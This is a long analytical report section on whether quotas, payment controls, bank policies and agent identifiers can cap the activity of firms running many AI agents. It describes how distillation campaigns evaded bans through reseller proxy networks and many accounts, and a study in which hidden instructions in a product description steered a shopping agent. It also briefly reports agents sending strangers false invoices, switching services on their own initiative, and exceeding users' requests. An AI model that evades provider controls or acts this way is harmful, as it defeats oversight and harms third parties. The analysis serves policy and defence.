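Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories were evading a ban as well as a quota. They reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access on a large scale. These services spread requests over many accounts at Anthropic and at cloud companies that offer Claude. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

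Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages about 670 per account. If each exchange was one request, an account on Anthropic's current Start tier could make that many in ten seconds. Even if each answer had been 10,000 tokens long, the total per account would be only $134 at the current price of Opus 5.5, well below the tier's $500 cap. Moonshot's average was higher, at least 3,400 exchanges per account if "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000. The Start tier still allows more than 3,400 requests in one minute.

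A per-account limit strict enough to stop the average fraudulent account would therefore stop a great many honest ones, because an ordinary developer running one agent can look much more demanding than a single account in a network of thousands. The one agent in Bottleneck Labs' 24-hour test made 1,129 tool calls, which is more than the number of exchanges the average fraudulent account had over the whole period.

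A later campaign had a similar profile. Eastland, in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, reports that Anthropic told American officials in a letter that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Alibaba had no comment. The campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, according to Kundu in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. That works out to about 640,000 exchanges a day in total, but only about 26 a day per account.

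### Buying access from a reseller

A deployer does not have to build such a network, because others sell access to theirs. Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru found more than 80,000 relay servers. A relay holds a pool of accounts and gives its customers keys to use them. The model provider sees only the relay, not who is using it or where they are.

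Over eight days of scanning, Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays on 457 networks. No hosting company had more than about 11 per cent of them, so pressuring any one host would have removed only a fraction. Some account sellers obtained credentials by exploiting promotional offers, and the researchers suspect that others were stolen. The researchers could measure traffic but not read it. They found 17 relays that sent about 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received, which is consistent with large-scale automated querying but does not prove distillation.

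Relays make it hard to apply a quota to a single deployer. A relay may spread one deployer's work over many accounts, so that each looks small. It may also run many deployers' work through one account, so a provider that bans the account for one customer's behaviour cuts off the others too. The provider's usage totals then reflect the reseller's business rather than any deployer's total activity.

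A disadvantage of this route is that the buyer cannot be sure which model answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the CISPA security research centre in Germany, identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Unidentified individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

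The team tested eight models at each of three of the services. It sent a fixed set of questions to each of the 24 endpoints and compared the answers with a database of how known models respond. For 11 of the 24 (45.83 per cent), the closest match was not the model advertised. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5, for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled test with known models, this fingerprinting method was right 96 per cent of the time and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of endpoints running the advertised model. A fingerprint can't prove which model a reseller runs, but errors at that rate would not explain 11 mismatches.

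A reseller's model could pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than the official version. Zhang and colleagues found that the official version of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of questions correctly on a medical exam, while the three resellers' versions, which all passed the fingerprint test, answered about 37 per cent correctly. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money.

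Newer evidence suggests that a determined buyer can still find a usable service. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. In the first round, seven of the ten cheapest relays and two of the other ten gave answers that differed measurably from the official models'. The remaining 11 did not, although the tests could have missed a relay that only occasionally substituted another model. Four relays returned tool calls even though the researchers had disabled tools, which could be dangerous if an agent's scaffold runs such calls without checking them. Five reported thousands more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests.

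Ten of the 20 relays advertised prices below the official ones. At those prices, their customers could avoid the provider's limit and also pay less, though possibly for a less reliable service. A firm that depends on its agents for income might avoid a supplier that could vanish or quietly switch models, but someone whose agents only need to succeed occasionally might accept the risk.

Attackers fit that second description. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attack software is widely available and that criminals combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An attacker whose reseller closes can therefore still switch to an open-weight model, which requires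 no provider account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the agency advises organisations to slow account creation and restrict sign-ups from disposable email services. That advice is for the targets of attacks, but slower sign-ups at a model provider would also make it more expensive for resellers to replace banned accounts.

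### Linking accounts by behaviour and payment

A network of accounts leaves evidence that a single account does not. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, form a pattern. Shared payment cards, IP addresses and timing add to the evidence. A provider that links the accounts can apply one quota to their combined use or ban them all.

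Linking changes the deployer's odds considerably. Suppose the provider has a 1 per cent chance of detecting any given account each month. If the firm's 519 accounts have no visible connection, it loses about five a month and replaces them for around $100. If finding one account exposes the rest, the chance that the firm loses everything within a month is

1 − 0.99⁵¹⁹ ≈ 99.5%.

The firm's natural response is to keep its accounts in unconnected groups. With groups of ten, it would lose about 10 per cent of its accounts a month on average. But accounts that share no payment method, address or pattern of work are harder to manage. The proxy networks that Anthropic described, with no single point of failure, are built to keep these losses small. Payment details also fail to link accounts when the money belongs to someone else. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale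 Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a brief summary of a later disclosure, mentions stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. A stolen key may also belong to a customer who has passed every identity check.

Being publicly identified can hurt a deployer more than losing accounts. Anthropic named the three laboratories and traced some accounts to individual researchers. Eastland reports that two American senators planned an amendment in June to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use American models' outputs to train competitors. For a company with a reputation and foreign customers, *D* in the formula could be far larger than the price of a few thousand accounts. An anonymous reseller has less to lose from being named and may be hard to identify.

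Anthropic has since reported much better results. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company controls how records of Claude's reasoning move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract those records, and restricts persistent offenders through bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

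These results show that a provider can make a large network of accounts much less useful, even when its operators are well funded, but not that it can enforce a quota on the firm with 200 copies. Anthropic's defence mainly protects Claude's reasoning, which distillers want and most customers can do without. The firm wants ordinary answers, such as web pages, sales letters and customer support, and blocking those would also block ordinary business.

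The firm's copies resemble one another because the same scaffold gives them similar instructions and tools. But thousands of unrelated customers may use the same popular agent software, so similar prompts are weak evidence of a common owner. Payment and network records are better evidence, especially when companies compare them. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and authorities, and Eastland reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange information about distillation. To limit a deployer's combined activity across providers, the providers would have to share each customer's running total, which is much more intrusive than exchanging evidence about suspected fraud.

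Linking accounts to one deployer also takes time. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still ran to more than 13 million exchanges. An investigation doesn't limit a network's total use in advance, as a spending cap does for a single account, because the network can keep running until the investigators finish.

### Privacy, exclusion and wrongful bans

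Identity checks require honest customers to hand over sensitive documents. At Anthropic, an outside company called Persona collects and stores the ID and selfie. Anthropic can consult the records, for example during an appeal, but it does not copy the images. It says it does not train models on the data and that its contracts restrict Persona to verification and fraud prevention. These rules reduce the risk of misuse, but they do not restore anonymity to a journalist or whistleblower who wants no record linking their name to their account.

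Some honest people cannot pass these identity checks. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and territories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic reject expired cards, scans and digital driving licences. OpenAI staff cannot manually override a result or give more details about a decision, although some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic invites customers to contact it if they have used up their attempts.

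Regional bans exclude many more people and help create demand for resellers. Most of the researchers whose papers are in the CISPA audit worked at institutions in places such as China, where official access is restricted. Zhang and colleagues do not treat using a reseller as misconduct in itself, given the restrictions, the prices and the pressure to publish. Ordinary requests from researchers who use resellers may also help to hide other people's distillation, since a relay can send both through the same pool of accounts.

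A provider can wrongly link accounts even when every customer is honest. Members of a university, or clients of an agency that builds agents for small businesses, may share a card, an internet address and a set of prompts. The share of flagged accounts that are honest depends on how common fraud is. A provider might have a million honest accounts and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them while catching 90 per cent of fraudulent ones. If there are also 25,000 fraudulent accounts, the detector flags 22,500 of those and 1,000 honest ones, so about 4 per cent of flagged accounts are honest. If there are only 1,000 fraudulent accounts, it flags 900 of those and the same 1,000 honest ones, so more than half of flagged accounts are honest. The Straits Times reports a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent for Anthropic's safeguards, but that figure concerns attempts to extract reasoning.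 Deciding whether two busy accounts have the same owner could be harder.

The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. These totals cover all violations, such as creating an account from an unsupported location (Anthropic, *Safeguards warnings and appeals*), so they do not measure how many people held several accounts.

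Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, 1,700 of 52,000 appeals succeeded, or about 3.3 per cent, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the campaign site No AI Lockout. A year earlier, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), 1,500 of 36,000 succeeded, or about 4.2 per cent. The 1,700 successes are 0.1 per cent of all bans in that half-year, but most banned users never appealed. If their bans were wrong as often as appeals succeeded, about 47,000 bans would have been wrongful. The true figure could be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, since Anthropic reviews its own decisions and may reject valid appeals.

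A provider could spare most people an identity check by requiring one only above a small monthly allowance. If unverified accounts could spend $20 a month, the firm would need 12,960 of them, and its bill would double if each account cost an extra $20. But one proxy network has already run more than 20,000 accounts at once, and if a reseller could create them for $1 each, they would add only 5% to the bill. The allowance would also be too small for many honest users. An agent that took in as many tokens as Bottleneck Labs' did would cost at least $64 a day at Opus 5.5's prices, even if every input token came from the cache. A hobbyist running it would need an identity check on the first day.

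## Spending limits enforced by banks, card networks and wallets

Besides model calls, the firm's 200 copies need to pay for things such as advertising, web addresses and hosting. Each purchase goes through a bank, card network or wallet company that can refuse it, whatever the scaffold's code does. Since 2025, payment companies have added controls for agents. Most of these controls let the deployer set the spending limit, so they suit a firm that worries about its own agents but do little to restrain a firm that wants its agents to spend as much as possible.

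### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the firm wants one copy of its agent to buy a web address and some hosting for at most $100 while nobody is watching. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has a mode for this. Google introduced AP2 in 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body. AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. An open mandate sets conditions, and a closed mandate covers one particular order.

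AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describe how such a purchase works:

1. The agent drafts open mandates. A screen that no language model controls, called a trusted surface, shows the conditions to a person at the firm, who signs or declines.
2. The agent puts together an order and the merchant signs it. A merchant that finds the instructions too vague can make the person come back and confirm.
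3. The agent signs closed mandates for the order, using a cryptographic key that the open mandates specify.
4. The company that supplies the firm's card credentials checks the payment against the conditions, and in some cases the card network does too. If everything matches, the agent receives a credential for this payment.
5. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the firm's conditions.
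6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the credential is for this order and sends the payment to the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it.

Someone can stop the purchase at every step except the third, which the agent carries out alone. The bank, the merchant or the credential company can also ask the person for extra confirmation, for example in a banking app.

Banks were making the decision in the last step long before AP2. Card issuers routinely decline payments because of the amount, the type of merchant, the number of recent purchases or an expired card. Newer systems build similar limits into a token that stands in for the card number. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tokens of the Agentic Commerce Protocol, another checkout system for agents. Each token has a maximum amount and an expiry time,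 and works in one currency, at one merchant and for one checkout. An agent that leaks such a token exposes much less money than one that leaks a card number.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the conditions that a user can attach to payments. They include a range for each amount, a list of permitted merchants, a range of dates, a frequency such as monthly, and a total budget. A payment passes the budget check only if

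amount already spent + new payment ≤ budget.

Under a mandate with a $1,000 budget, the first ten payments of $100 pass and the eleventh fails. Whoever checks the mandate has to keep the running total, which covers only payments under that mandate. If the firm signs a separate $1,000 mandate for each of 200 copies of its agent, the copies can spend $200,000 in total without breaking any condition.

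### What the mandates protect

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker and the user as the authority. Published security tests mostly do the same, and several show how an agent can go wrong even when every signature is valid.

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on an early version of AP2 and hid instructions in a product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and the mandates remained valid. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to the newer version and rated eight as high risk. They had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment existed. Jiang and colleagues used software to search AP2 and three other protocols for harmful sequences of messages. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, in which individually valid steps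 can combine into a wrong payment or delivery.

A cap is useful because an agent can be fooled. If the credential company properly enforces a $100 mandate, a misled agent can waste at most $100. The company must itself count spending against the mandate. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection, but the deployer writes the agent's software and could leave that rule out. Aviv and colleagues rate mandate reuse as slightly more serious when a system has several agents, since they can present the same mandate at the same time.

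None of these tests treats heavy spending by a willing user as an attack. The dishonest users that Aviv and colleagues describe deny having approved a payment, tamper with stored credentials or dispute their own inputs. A firm that knowingly signs a mandate for $1 million is using AP2 correctly. The documentation of UCP, a related protocol for online shopping by agents, describes the checkout mandate as one that "protects business" and the payment mandate as one that "protects funds". People outside the transaction, such as those who receive the firm's unwanted sales letters, have no role in the scheme.

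### Paying a few cents at a time

Cards suit a $100 order better than a single database lookup because each payment carries a fixed fee. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard American rate for online card payments as 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. On a one-cent purchase, the fee is about 30 times the price.

The x402 protocol avoids this fee by using stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. Agents usually pay in USDC, which tracks the dollar. The protocol is named after an old web status code, 402, which means "Payment Required". As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains, the agent first requests something from a server, which replies with the code and its payment terms. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The seller, or a company called a facilitator acting for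 the seller, checks the signature and settles the payment on a blockchain.

Payments over x402 are frequent and small. Jiang and colleagues cite more than 75 million transactions in 30 days. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase runs a facilitator that has processed more than 100 million transactions worth $28 million, an average of about 28 cents each. Stripe's card fee on a payment of that size would be 31 cents.

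No bank approves an x402 payment. The seller or its facilitator can reject it, but the deployer's main protection is whoever holds the key that signs payments. Spending controls have to apply before the key holder signs, because blockchain transfers are irreversible. A limit on the size of each payment isn't enough, because an agent that makes one 28-cent payment per second stays under a $1 limit per payment but spends about $24,000 a day.

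### Wallet rules outside the agent's code

Fireblocks, a company that holds digital assets for businesses, offers an x402 agent and tells customers that the agent "enforces no spending limit of its own". The agent doesn't have the signing key, so it must send each payment to Fireblocks, which applies the customer's policy before signing. The policy can set a maximum per payment and per hour or day, restrict who may receive money, and require a person's approval above a certain amount.

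Fireblocks enforces these rules on its own systems, so they hold even if an attacker takes over the computer running the agent. The agent's software can also keep a list of permitted merchants, which Fireblocks treats as an extra layer of defence because someone who controls the computer might be able to change it.

The wallet's balance provides another limit. If the policy allows *v* dollars a day and the firm puts a total of *F* dollars into the wallet, then over *d* days

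spending ≤ the smaller of *v* × *d* and *F*.

An agent with a cap of $50 a day and $400 of funding can spend at most $400 in a month, although the daily cap alone would allow $1,500. Fireblocks recommends small balances and regular top-ups for this reason. It also recommends a separate wallet for each agent or team of agents, so that a compromised agent can't reach the others' money. A firm with 200 such wallets would have a monthly limit of $80,000.

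Fireblocks advises customers to require two approvers for any change to the rules, which makes it hard for an agent or a single careless employee to loosen them. But both approvers answer to the customer, so the customer can raise the limits it set whenever it likes, even though Fireblocks enforces them.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, has announced a similar arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*, the owner of an "Account Wallet" creates "Virtual Wallets" for agents and sets their spending caps, transaction limits and approved merchants. An agent that reaches its cap can request more money. Cloudflare also plans to alert the customer's administrators to unusual spending.

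Such wallets, like model providers' spending caps, protect careless deployers. But an agent can harm others at almost no cost to its deployer. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, an agent sent strangers false invoices totaling $12,350. A strict limit on its payments would not have prevented this, because the agent was requesting money rather than spending it.

### Caps that do not add up

A payment company's spending limit may not cap an agent's total spending. Stripe Projects lets coding agents open accounts with more than 60 software suppliers and pay them. Cloudflare (2026), one of those suppliers, announced in April that Stripe would by default limit an agent's spending to $100 a month with each supplier. An agent that uses 20 suppliers could therefore spend up to $2,000 a month.

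According to Stripe, even a "global" limit is a default cap that applies to each supplier separately, so a global limit of $100 allows $300 of spending across three suppliers. A customer who wants to spend no more than $100 in total has to divide that amount among the suppliers.

The default spending cap may vary. Kernel, another supplier, says it is "often" $50 a month, which is too little for Kernel's $200 plan. Kernel's instructions are to check that the developer's cap covers the plan before upgrading, or to ask the developer to raise it. According to Stripe's *projects billing*, a single command changes either kind of cap.

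The separate caps reflect how the service handles payments. Under Stripe's terms, each supplier is the seller for its own charges and collects them with a payment token. But Stripe has the information to enforce a combined limit. In *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, Banna, who leads the product, describes a view that shows the customer's spending across all suppliers. Banna presents the caps as a way to keep an agent from using up the customer's whole budget at one supplier. They do that well, and they also cover all copies of an agent that share a Stripe account, so two hundred copies can spend no more at Cloudflare than one could.

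Payment services therefore add up different things:

| Service | What counts towards one cap | What the cap leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 budget | Payments under one mandate | Payments under other mandates |
| Fireblocks, with a wallet per agent | Payments from one agent's wallet | Payments from the other agents' wallets |
| Stripe Projects | One customer's payments to one supplier | The customer's payments to other suppliers |

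If all the money a firm's agents spend comes from one bank account, the bank can see roughly how much leaves the account, but not always what the agents bought. The bank misses some of the spending if the firm also uses an account at another bank or the agents spend their earnings directly from a wallet.

### Limits that the account holder cannot lift

Banks impose limits that customers can't change. A card issuer decides how much credit to give, and a bank can set a maximum for transfers. Banks can also refuse particular kinds of payment. The Daily Hodl's *JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo Warn Zelle Transactions May* (January 2026) reported that Chase no longer let customers use Zelle, an American transfer service, to pay contacts they had made through social media. About half of the scams that Chase's customers reported had started on social media.

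Banks also have to check customers' identities and look for signs of money laundering, and they can freeze or close an account against its owner's wishes. According to a 2025 memo from the US Senate Banking Committee, 8,056 complaints over three years came from consumers who said a financial institution had improperly closed their deposit account, and another 3,899 came from consumers who said they could not open one. The complaints show that people can lose accounts they want to keep, though they do not prove that the banks were wrong.

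These limits are external, but few of them measure how much an agent does. A credit limit protects the lender, who will usually raise it as a customer's income grows. Money-laundering checks concern where money comes from and goes. If the firm's agents sell ordinary web pages to identifiable customers, the firm could pass those checks whether it ran 200 copies of an agent or 2,000.

The main controls differ in who can loosen them and whom they protect:

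| Control | Who can loosen it | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | The principal, by signing another | The principal and the merchant |
| Fireblocks or Cloudflare wallet rules | The wallet's owner | The wallet's owner |
| Stripe Projects cap | The customer | The customer |
| Credit limit | The card issuer | The card issuer |
| Money-laundering checks | The bank, within the law | The public and the bank |

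### Banks that turn outside agents away

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab said that outside agents could not move money in their customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*. The announcements followed Meta's launch of Muse, a personal assistant, which raised the prospect of millions of people giving an agent their banking passwords.

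National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) gives details for three of the four. On October 13, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, citing the risk of "rogue agents". On October 16, Citigroup said it did not permit outside agents to log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms. The same day, Schwab's chief executive said the firm was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money.

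Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to deposits until it has worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). The bank wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Its position comes from a television interview on October 14.

Agents that log in with customers' passwords create a security problem for banks. According to National Law Review, the bank's systems can't distinguish such an agent from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, and the bank keeps no separate record of what it did. There is little evidence of harm, though. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* relays reports that some agents tried to do more than their users had asked, but found no confirmed case of a customer losing money. Morgan Stanley also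 began blocking outside agents, though it said it had seen no rogue ones on its platforms.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move idle cash from a current account that pays 0.1 per cent into one that pays 3 per cent or more. According to The Paypers, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that it would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year to pay 3 per cent on their interest-free deposits. JPMorgan and Schwab are building their own AI tools. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions on agents.

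A customer can't remove these blocks by changing a setting, so they are a stronger limit than a wallet policy. But they apply only to agents that log in to accounts, and an agent that pays with a card or token doesn't need to log in. They are also aimed at assistants that other companies run for consumers. A firm that writes its own agent software is the account holder, and its bank might have trouble telling the agent from an employee.

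Another bank may accept the agent. National Law Review reports that Wells Fargo has no outright block. Wells Fargo's terms from November 24 treat anything an agent does as authorised by the customer and let the bank end an agent's access at any time. From January 2027, Chase will also treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own if the customer has given the agent access. Terms like these give customers a strong reason to limit agents they don't trust, because the customer bears the loss, but they don't make a firm more cautious about losses that fall on third parties.

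### Restricting agents' access to payments

Hadfield and colleagues proposed broader restrictions in August 2026, two months before the banks' announcements. They observe that the new payment protocols mostly standardise how agents pay and do not address the danger that an agent could accumulate great financial power. They suggest that governments or payment companies could make agents meet thorough compliance requirements before they transact, limit the kinds of transactions agents may make, and set up procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

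Someone other than the principal would then choose the limit. A rule might allow a business's agents to spend $5,000 a month in total before a person at the bank had to review the account. Unlike a Fireblocks policy, such a rule would apply to both the firm with 200 copies and its competitors. Enforcing it would require a way to recognise agents' payments and add them up across banks, which neither AP2 nor the banks' October policies provide.

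Spending limits for AI agents are hard to separate from limits on ordinary automation, because companies already use software to pay salaries and restock shelves. A limit low enough to hold back a firm that uses AI agents could also disrupt a supermarket. If the rule applied only to software that uses a language model, the firm could avoid it by letting the model choose the purchases and having a simple program make the payments.

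Hadfield and colleagues worry about driving agents to less regulated systems, mainly cryptocurrency, which lacks a significant barrier to entry, an identity layer, reversible payments and oversight. They considered extending identity checks across the economy but judged this too burdensome and hard to apply uniformly. As a starting point, they suggest that AI companies train agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly authorised it.

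Such training could stop an agent from switching to cryptocurrency on its own initiative, the way the mail-sending agent in the Bottleneck Labs experiment switched to a second mail service. It would not stop the firm deploying it, which could authorise the switch or pick a model whose developer had not trained it to refuse.

### What issuers and exchanges can still block

Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes how agents can enter decentralised finance, where programs on a blockchain do the work of banks and brokers, much more easily than conventional finance. A conventional institution requires an agent to go through account opening, identity checks and screening for money laundering. On a blockchain, software can control an address and start making transactions without such an account.

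Coinbase's facilitator declines x402 payments that involve sanctioned or high-risk addresses, but sellers do not have to use it. According to Coinbase's documentation, the protocol is "permissionless" and anyone can run a facilitator. x402's documentation lists several others. Sellers can also verify and settle payments themselves. An address that Coinbase rejects can still buy from sellers who use a less strict facilitator or none.

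Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can block an address from sending or receiving the coin, whichever facilitator the seller uses. But anyone can create more addresses from new cryptographic keys at almost no cost, just as participants in Douceur's networks could create more identities. A deployer who keeps a little money in each of many addresses loses little when Circle blocks one. Some other cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can block an address.

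Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can check customers' identities and freeze their accounts. These controls matter as long as the firm's suppliers want dollars. An agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on services priced in stablecoins does not need an exchange.

So far, x402 is a small market. Coinbase's facilitator had handled $28 million, from more than 100 million payments by many buyers. That sum would cover the firm's $259,000 monthly bill for model output for about nine years. The range of things an agent can buy this way may grow quickly, since Cloudflare has introduced a service that lets websites charge for data and content through x402.

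A spending limit that applies only to agents would be hard to enforce at settlement. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation. Circle can block a reported address, but it can't tell from the transfer alone whether a person or an agent made it. A seller who wants to treat agents differently has to identify them before accepting the payment.

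## Identifying and registering agents to the parties they deal with

Merchants and websites could recognise an agent by its agent identifier, a credential that the agent shows to others and that is traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an AI system's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to find its maintenance history. The proposed ID combines a unique string of characters with attributes, which can be any information about the AI system, such as safety test results, past incidents or the other systems it has started. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes external systems that would also attribute actions to particular agents or their principals, and would help detect and remedy harm.

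### What an identifier can name

A person has one body and usually keeps one legal identity for life, but software can run in many copies at once. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of standards, separate the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person has delegated. Chan and colleagues attach their IDs to an "instance", which is roughly one chat session with one user. Copying, splitting and merging affect each kind of identifier differently:

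| What the identifier names | The firm runs 200 copies | A copy starts helpers | Two copies merge their histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | All share one identifier with every other customer's agents | No change if the helpers use the same model | No change |
| Running copy | 200 identifiers | Each helper needs its own, with a link to its parent | The merged copy needs links to both parents |
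| Deployment (one set of instructions and tools) | One identifier | A new one for each helper with different instructions | A new one if the instructions change |
| Responsible person | All lead to the firm | Helpers also lead to the firm | No change, unless the copies had different principals |

A hospital could use a model identifier to learn which safety tests a model has passed, but it can't use one to identify the firm deploying the agent. A deployment identifier is often a hash of the agent's instructions, so the firm could get a new one by changing a word in them.

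Identifiers for running copies of an agent help investigators find the copy that went wrong, especially if each identifier can be traced to the copy that started that one. Chan and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an AI to run a personalised influence campaign. The AI starts many others, each targeting one person. An investigator with the ID of one of these can trace it back to the original, and from there find the rest. Hadfield and colleagues also want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, whether the agent exists for "20 milliseconds or 20 years".

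A cap on a firm's total activity needs an identifier for the responsible person, because only that identifier stays the same when the firm changes models, rewrites instructions or starts more copies of an agent. Stopping one faulty copy without stopping the others also requires an identifier for each copy.

### How identification could restrain an agent

The case for identifiers as a limit on agents rests on three premises:

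1. An identifier prevents nothing by itself. An agent can send 10,000 unwanted sales letters with a valid credential attached to each.
2. An identifier lets other parties count what a principal's agents do, attribute a harmful act to someone, and revoke the agent's credential.
3. A deployer who wants to avoid this can have its agents show no identifier, or get them new ones.

Identifiers therefore restrain such a deployer only if counterparties refuse or restrict unidentified agents and new identifiers are hard to get. If identifiers are easy to get, the deployer can mount a Sybil attack, as it can with accounts at a model provider.

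Counterparties have mixed incentives to be strict. A bank that might have to cover a fraudulent payment has reason to ask who is responsible for an agent, but a merchant that turns away unidentified agents may lose sales to one that accepts them. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies that let AI systems make financial transactions rate-limit systems without IDs but still admit them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues for a much stricter rule, under which organisations would admit only agents registered to an identified legal person.

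Voluntary adoption has worked before, as Chan and colleagues note with the example of HTTPS, which websites use to prove with certificates that they own their addresses. HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and others pressed for it. But an honest website gains visitors' trust by having a certificate, whereas a firm that wants to exceed a limit gains nothing by helping others count its agents.

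### Agents that sign their web requests

Some agents already identify themselves to websites with a method called Web Bot Auth. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes the method. An agent's operator publishes a cryptographic key at a web address. The agent signs each request with a matching secret key and includes the address. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature, and can then admit, block or limit all requests that use that address.

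According to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs all its outgoing web requests using the standard the draft builds on, and Cloudflare verifies signed requests from agents. A website can therefore distinguish the ChatGPT agent's requests from an impostor's. The signature doesn't show which customer the agent is working for, so blocking the address would block every customer's agent.

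A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at the address signed the message. Meunier and Major say that it doesn't reveal who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. If the firm signs for all 200 copies with keys from one address, a website can count them together. But the firm can instead publish keys at 200 addresses, and a site that allows each unfamiliar address 100 requests a day would then let the firm make 20,000 a day.

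Meunier and Major designed the protocol for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", and they do not try to prevent an operator from abandoning one address for another. The protocol also has no way to revoke a key. An operator can remove a stolen key from its address, but websites may keep accepting the key until their stored copies expire, which takes a day in the draft's example. A site that objects to an agent can block it but can't cancel its key for other sites.

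### The pseudonymous registry

The registry that Hadfield and colleagues describe, which participants in their August 2026 workshop designed, would connect an agent to a real person or company without showing the name to everyone the agent meets. It would work in four steps:

1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties it to its principal and issues a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". The registry can also hold a profile that lists the agent's underlying models, its test results, its principal, and what it may do on whose authority.
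2. The agent shows the identifier to a counterparty. Like a car's licence plate, it means little by itself.
3. The counterparty decides how much to check. It can ignore the identifier, confirm with the registry that it exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile, such as proof that the agent may transfer a large sum.
4. If the agent causes harm, the registry or a neutral party that stores the sensitive data discloses all or part of it through a legal process.

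Agents would have to provide more information when the stakes are higher. People need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and Hadfield and colleagues similarly suggest that agents might have to provide extra information before they open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. They expect the system to start with existing technical standards and voluntary adoption by industry, without new legislation or a new government body.

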